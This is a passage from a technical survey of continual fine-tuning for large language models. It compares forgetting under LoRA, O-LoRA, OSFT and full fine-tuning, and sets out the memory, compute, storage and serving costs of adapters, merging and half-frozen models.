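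As a control, they shrank a pretrained piece of similar size, which made forgetting worse. This control is imperfect because shrinking a pretrained piece removes old knowledge, while shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, and undoing any part of an update tends to reduce forgetting. Under the curvature formula, scaling a whole update to 70% would remove about half of the damage, and a model that has overshot its best score may lose no accuracy. A better control would shrink some other part of the update by the same amount. Li and colleagues came closer to this in their comparison of six adapter methods, where undoing the changes to the strongest singular directions also reduced forgetting the most.

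In the six-task sequence, each merged adapter added its own intruder dimensions, so they accumulated. LoRA can therefore forget less than full fine-tuning after one round and more after six. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that developers should keep separate adapters for separate tasks instead of merging them. They also suggest that when two models do equally well on the new task, developers choose the one with fewer intruder dimensions, which can be counted without any data.

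### Filtering and constraining successive updates

Filtering removes the harmful part of an adapter's update and needs no old data. Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *SLoRA* that removing the less important components of a second task's adapter improved performance on the first task. They concluded that LoRA updates carry noise that builds up over a sequence of tasks. Their method identifies noisy components by comparing the update's directions with the base model's, with separate versions for online and offline continual learning. It filtered out more than 30% of the adapter parameters, reduced forgetting by 29% and raised final accuracy by up to 12%.

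Other methods limit where each new update can go. O-LoRA, the method that sums its adapters, also penalises overlap between the directions of each new adapter and those of earlier ones. Nayak and colleagues compared it with simpler policies on T5-Large, averaging the final accuracy over three task orders:

| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter trained on and on | 43.7 | 1.6 |
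| A new adapter each round, no constraint | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| OSFT | 75.9 | 71.3 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| A separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 |

Starting a new adapter for each task accounts for most of the improvement over training one adapter throughout, and the penalty adds another 8 or 9 points. The single adapter's accuracy of 1.6% is far below chance on tasks with a few possible labels, so it was probably answering questions from earlier tasks with the labels of a recent one.

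Perpendicular adapters can still interfere. Suppose one adapter responds to the input direction (1, 0) and a later one to (0, 1). An old input of (1, 1) activates both, so the later adapter changes the output for the old task. Reducing overlap still helps. ELLA, which also constrains overlap, did much better than plain merged adapters in Dragomir and colleagues' four-task test.

OSFT, which Nayak and colleagues propose, applies a constraint of this kind to full fine-tuning and adds no modules. At the start of each round, it does the following:

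1. It splits every weight matrix into singular pieces.
2. It runs examples from the previous task through the model and measures how similar each layer's output is to its input. Dividing by the average over all layers gives an importance score $I$.
3. It freezes the largest pieces, keeping a share $0.1+0.7I$ of them. An average layer keeps 80%, and one with half the average importance keeps 45%.
4. It trains the remaining small pieces and holds their directions perpendicular to the frozen ones.

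The paper describes the constraint with the formula

$$\nabla W_{proj}=\nabla W-U_hU_h^\top\,\nabla W\,V_hV_h^\top$$

in which the columns of $U_h$ and $V_h$ are the frozen output and input directions. By itself, this wouldn't protect old inputs fully, because an input made up only of frozen directions could still produce a new output in an unfrozen one. Step 4 is stricter. The trainable pieces respond only to input directions perpendicular to the frozen ones, so such an input gives the same result as before.

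The method depends on old tasks mainly using the large pieces. Nayak and colleagues checked this on one feed-forward matrix of Granite 8B, where the three largest directions responded to old data with strengths of 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8. The evidence from other matrices is less clear. When they discarded the smallest 10% of the pieces in attention key matrices, 9 of 12 benchmark results fell below the original model's, so not all of the small pieces were spare capacity.

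On the eight TRACE tasks, OSFT ended with an average accuracy of 48.4 on Llama 2 Chat 7B, against 41.3 for O-LoRA and 23.0 for full fine-tuning. The O-LoRA and full fine-tuning figures match the original TRACE results for 500 training examples per task. With 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning had scored 48.7, so the comparison is fair only if OSFT also trained on 500. Nayak and colleagues report a forgetting score (BWT) of −7.1 for OSFT and −6.2 for O-LoRA, but their formula divides by seven tasks where the original benchmark divides by eight. Dividing by eight would give OSFT −6.2 as well.

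OSFT did better at preserving the original model's abilities. After eight rounds it scored 47.7 on a broad test of factual knowledge, up from 46.6 at the start. It lost to the original chat model on only 20% of instruction-following prompts and won on 24%. Its score on school maths still fell from 26.1 to 7.7.

The method protects the original abilities better than the new tasks, possibly because it chooses which pieces to freeze by size. Each round trains only the small pieces, and the next round ranks the pieces again. If the newly trained pieces are still too small to be frozen, the next round can overwrite what they learned.

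## What each approach costs to train, store and serve

Even a method that forgets less is a poor choice if training doesn't fit on the available chips or every customer's version needs its own server. Fine-tuning uses memory and time during training and disk space for each finished version. It also affects memory use and speed on the servers that run the model. Freezing half of a model means training takes fewer resources and each version takes less disk space, but the server still has to load a full-sized model.

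### Training memory

During training, the chips hold the weights, a gradient for every weight that trains, the optimizer's records (for Adam, two running averages per trained weight) and the activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass reuses. *Grass* (2024) reports that LLaMA-13B, at two bytes per number, takes 24 GB for weights, 24 GB for gradients, 49 GB for Adam's averages and 2 GB for activations. The activations are that small only because the batch had 256 tokens.

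A frozen weight needs no gradient and no averages. If a model has $N$ weights and $T$ of them train, the total before activations is

$$2N+6T\ \text{bytes}$$

Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers often keep gradients and averages as four-byte numbers, which raises the total to $2N+12T$. The table applies both formulas to Llama 3.1 8B. HFT trains 57% of this model's weights because it always trains the embeddings and output head, which hold about a billion of them.

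| What trains | Trained weights | Memory, two-byte records | Memory, four-byte records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8.0 billion | 64 GB | 112 GB |
| HFT's half | 4.5 billion | 43 GB | 70 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.044 billion | 16 GB | 17 GB |

HFT uses about a third less memory than full fine-tuning, and LoRA uses at least three quarters less. Thinking Machines Lab says full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes slightly more chips than running it.

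HFT saves little activation memory. The query, key and value matrices all take the same input, and HFT always trains at least one of them, so that input has to be stored in every layer. The backward pass also has to reach the embeddings at the bottom. Freezing the lowest layers as a block avoids both problems. *RoSA* (2026), which trains a changing block of layers, notes that frozen early layers need no gradients, averages or stored activations, and that the backward pass can stop there. But Zheng and colleagues froze only the bottom three layers of a 32-layer model, which would save less than a tenth of the activation memory.

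Freezing individual weights saves memory less easily than freezing whole matrices. According to *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026), the usual software applies a mask of zeros and ones but still allocates optimizer records for the whole matrix. To save memory, it has to store only the active entries, with an index to locate them. Aguilar's weight-by-weight masks would need software that does this, but HFT doesn't because it freezes whole matrices, which standard training software can do with one setting.

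Selecting blocks or columns is a compromise. *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) selects blocks of 256 by 256 weights and uses a custom layer that never computes gradients for the other weights. *S²FT* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) reorders the units inside a feed-forward block. Swapping two rows of the up and gate matrices, and the matching columns of the down matrix, leaves the block's output unchanged, so the method can move the few units it trains to the front, where their weights form one dense slab. Compared with full fine-tuning, this reduced training memory by a factor of 1.4 to 3.0 and ran 1.5 to 2.7 times faster. It also improved on LoRA by about 10% in both memory and speed.

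### Training time

For a square matrix with $N$ rows, Thinking Machines Lab counts $N^2$ multiplications in the forward pass, $N^2$ to carry the gradient back to the layer's input, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the weights. Freezing the matrix removes only the weight gradient. LoRA removes it too and adds a little work for its thin matrices:

$$\frac{2N^2+6Nr}{3N^2}$$

With $N=4{,}096$ and rank $r=16$, the ratio is 0.67. Freezing half of the matrices removes half of the weight-gradient work, so HFT should take about 83% (2.5/3) of the time of a full update.

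Hui and colleagues measured a larger time saving, 31.5%, when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TÜLU V2. They timed the whole program on a machine with eight chips, so their figure includes updating the weights and exchanging gradients between chips, which also take less time when fewer weights train. But they also found that freezing just 8.3% of the layer weights cut the time by 11.0%. Skipping work on frozen weights can't save more than those weights' share of the time, so variation between runs, or a memory limit that slowed the full run, may have inflated the results. A more cautious estimate is a saving of between 17% and 31%.

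LoRA uses less computation per pass than full fine-tuning, but this saving can disappear if it needs more passes. In Biderman and colleagues' chat experiment, LoRA needed twice as many passes and would have used about 35% more computation in total.

### Storing a hundred versions

A company that keeps 100 versions of an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight needs 16 GB for each full copy. For a half-frozen version, it can store only the trained matrices and load the rest from the base model. For an adapter, it stores only the thin matrices. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million.

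| What the company stores | Each version | 100 versions, with the base where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 16 GB | 1.6 TB |
| The trained half of the weights | 8 GB | 0.8 TB |
| HFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 GB | 0.9 TB |
| LoRA adapters, rank 256 | 1.4 GB | 156 GB |
| LoRA adapters, rank 16 | 88 MB | 25 GB |

The half-frozen figures are for 100 versions that each came from the same base in a single round. HFT makes a new choice of which weights to freeze in each round, so after two rounds a version differs from the original in about three quarters of its layer weights. The company could store each round's changes separately, but it would then need the files from earlier rounds to rebuild the latest model.

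When the changed weights are scattered, their positions must also be stored. *Step-by-Step Unmasking for Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a format that stores two 32-bit indices and a 64-bit value for each changed weight, or 16 bytes. That works well when very few weights change, but for half of an 8-billion-weight model it would take 64 GB, four times the size of a full copy. Marking the changed weights with one bit per weight in the model and storing their values in two bytes each would take about 9 GB. When HFT freezes whole matrices, recording which ones changed takes only one bit per matrix.

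*DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) stores a fully fine-tuned model as a compressed difference from its base model instead of a full copy. It sets at least two of every four neighbouring entries in the difference to zero and stores the rest in 4 or 2 bits. With 4 bits, each group of four weights takes 12 bits, including the positions of the remaining entries, compared with 64 bits in the original. This is a 5.3-fold reduction, close to the 5.4-fold reduction measured on a 7B Llama model.

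The 2-bit version made the same difference 10.4 times smaller, and the model's scores on three tests were no lower than before. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model with a similar 4-bit method cut its score on the first test from 80.9 to 67.2. Differences compress better because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. On Gemma 2 2B, the 2-bit version made the difference only 4.1 times smaller.

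With tenfold compression, 100 fully fine-tuned versions and their base would take about 176 GB, a fifth as much as uncompressed half-frozen versions. Saving disk space is therefore a weak reason to freeze weights.

### Many adapters on one server

Storage is much cheaper than memory on the chips that answer requests. An 80 GB chip can hold at most five full copies of the 8-billion-weight model, with no room left for the requests' data. The base model and 100 rank-16 adapters would fit in 25 GB.

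The server can also process requests for different adapters together. If request $i$ uses adapter $a_i$ and its input to a layer is $x_i$, the layer's output is

$$y_i=Wx_i+\frac{\alpha}{r}B_{a_i}A_{a_i}x_i$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every request, so the chip computes it for the whole batch at once. *Punica* (2023) introduced a GPU program that computes the second term for many adapters at once, grouping requests that share an adapter. LMSYS's *Recipe for Serving Thousands of Concurrent LoRA Adapters* (2023) describes S-LoRA, which also handles adapters of different ranks in the same batch. S-LoRA manages adapter weights and the memory of ongoing conversations in one pool, and raised throughput by up to four times. The widely used open-source servers vLLM and SGLang now offer batched adapters as a standard feature.

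At rank 16, an adapter adds less than 1% to the multiplications for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The measured slowdown can be much larger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, ran batches of 256 requests on vLLM 0.30.0, released in September 2026, and varied the number of adapters the requests used:

| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 ms per step | 48.8 ms per step |
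| Mistral 7B | 35.7 ms per step | 80.0 ms per step |

Most of the extra time is spent on GPU blocks that have no requests to process. For each adapter, vLLM launches enough blocks to handle the whole batch, even when only a few requests use that adapter. If each block handles 16 requests, an adapter with 10 requests needs one block but gets 16. Li, Wang and colleagues matched the launches to the actual number of requests and tuned the block sizes. With 128 adapters, throughput rose 2.3 times on the 3B model and 2.4 times on Mistral, without skipping any adapter computation.

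The full system also stops applying an adapter partway through some answers, which raised the gains to 2.6 and 3.0 times. The full system lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. On school maths with the 3B model, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found minimal overhead when vLLM served Qwen3-8B with only three adapters on consumer graphics cards. In larger clusters, added latency can force the operator to accept fewer requests, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). When a model is split across several chips, vLLM by default doesn't split all of the adapter matrices, so each chip repeats some of the storage and computation. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) warns that this duplication matters most at high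 ranks or with many adapters.

A server can keep only some of its adapters in memory. In *MinT*, Mind Lab (2026) built a catalogue of a million adapters for a service that trains and runs them. One server process kept hundreds of these in ordinary memory and used up to 64 in a single batch. Loading an adapter for the first time can delay other users' requests. In one test, the slowest 5% of existing users' requests waited over 20 seconds for their first token. Mind Lab reduced these delays by loading new adapters in the background and accepting requests for them only once they were ready.

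### Routed adapters

Mixture-of-experts adapters take longer to run because the router may choose different experts for every token and every layer. *AdaFuse* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured three such designs on Llama 2 7B, which took 2.4 ms per token without adapters. With the adapters, it took 8.5, 8.6 and 25.3 ms, increases of 254% to 954%, although they added less than 1% to the arithmetic. Each expert needs two GPU operations, and launching one can take longer than the small multiplication it performs. In one layer of one design, the adapters took 0.05 ms and the pretrained matrix took 0.03 ms.

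Their own design makes one routing decision at the first adapted layer and uses it for all the others. It then merges the chosen experts into the model before processing the token, using a single GPU launch for all layers. This took 3.1 ms per token, 29% more than the plain model. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions was 83.6%, against 84.2% for the best routed design and 81.2% for ordinary LoRA.

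Li, Kong and colleagues tested one request at a time, which suits this method. Requests in a normal batch may need different experts, so no single merged copy of the weights would work for all of them. The 29% figure probably doesn't apply to a busy server.

### What merging gains and loses

A developer can avoid adapter overhead by merging the adapter into the base weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* notes that a single LoRA-adapted model then runs with no added latency. The merged model also works with any software that runs the base model. But merged versions no longer share a base, so 100 of them take the same 1.6 TB as 100 full copies.

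Merging also takes time. Mind Lab compared loading a new adapter onto a server that already held the base with writing out a merged model and loading that:

| | Qwen3-4B, adapter | Qwen3-4B, merged | Qwen3-30B, adapter | Qwen3-30B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 0.26 GB | 8.1 GB | 1.7 GB | 61.1 GB |
| Time to prepare and load | 0.04 s | 71.8 s | 46.5 s | 402.2 s |
| First request | 4.1 s | 55.7 s | 117.3 s | 156.1 s |
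| Speed afterwards, tokens per second | 15.6 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The merged models generated text 32% and 21% faster once they were running. Merging the 4B model added about 123 seconds at the start, including the slower first request, and then saved 0.016 seconds per token, so it would save time overall after about 8,000 tokens. For the 30B model, the figure is about 13,000. These estimates use speeds from one small test, but they suggest that a version with steady traffic quickly makes up the time spent merging. A version that the developer will replace within minutes may not.

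### HFT's argument about deployment

Plain LoRA no longer poses the "significant obstacles to model deployment and continual fine-tuning" that Hui and colleagues attribute to added modules, and it no longer needs the customised deployment they say it requires. Merging an adapter produces an ordinary model, as HFT does, and standard servers can run an unmerged one. Further fine-tuning is no harder to set up, since a developer can resume training the adapter, start a new one or train the merged model. Repeatedly training and merging adapters can cause forgetting, but that is a separate problem, and freezing doesn't avoid it either.

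The objection is stronger for routed adapters and memory layers, which change the architecture itself.

Serving many HFT versions is difficult because each trained matrix needs its own full-sized multiplication, and the trained matrices may differ between versions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that multiplication is 128 times the work of a rank-16 adapter. Yang, Leng and colleagues estimate that LISA, which randomly freezes most layers, allows at most a tenth as many versions as LoRA in the same memory. Freezing only half of the weights, as HFT does, would allow even fewer.

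An update confined to a few rows or columns doesn't have this problem. If only $s$ columns of a matrix change, the update has rank at most $s$, so a developer can write it as a product of two thin matrices and serve it like a LoRA adapter. Yang, Leng and colleagues use this property to serve their models. The property wouldn't help SSU, which trains half of the columns.

For larger changes, Yao and colleagues keep one copy of the base model in memory, compute its part for the whole batch, and add the result from each version's compressed difference from the base. Their server handled 2 to 12 times as many requests as vLLM did when serving the full models. They tested fully fine-tuned models, but the method should also work on half-frozen ones, whose differences would be smaller.

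### When each approach pays off

For one model that a company keeps improving, storage and serving hardly affect the choice. Even eight full copies take only 128 GB, and all three approaches can produce an ordinary model. Training hardware is usually the limit. Freezing makes sense if a full update is slightly too large for the available chips and a low-rank update learns too little. LoRA fits on much less hardware, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that merging it round after round can cause forgetting to accumulate.

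Adapters have the clearest advantage when many customers each need their own version of a model, because most versions receive few requests. Yao and colleagues cite usage figures in which the base Llama 3.1 70B handled about a billion tokens a day, while some fine-tuned versions handled fewer than 10 million. Chips dedicated to one of those versions would sit idle most of the time. If one customer's traffic can fill a server, it makes sense to merge that customer's adapter into the base weights. Customers whose tasks need full fine-tuning can still share a server if each version is stored as a compressed set of differences from the base model.

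Frequent updates favour adapters even for a single customer. Reinforcement learning is the extreme case, because the model has to generate new attempts after each update. Mind Lab ran three reinforcement learning jobs side by side on one copy of Qwen3-4B, swapping only the adapters and their optimizer states. The jobs finished in 1,736 seconds, compared with 3,081 seconds when run one after another, and peak memory was the same. Returning to an earlier version means selecting an older adapter file. Storing each version as a compressed difference from the base model suits frequent updates less well, since Yao and colleagues needed about half an hour on one consumer graphics card to compress each new version of a 7B model.
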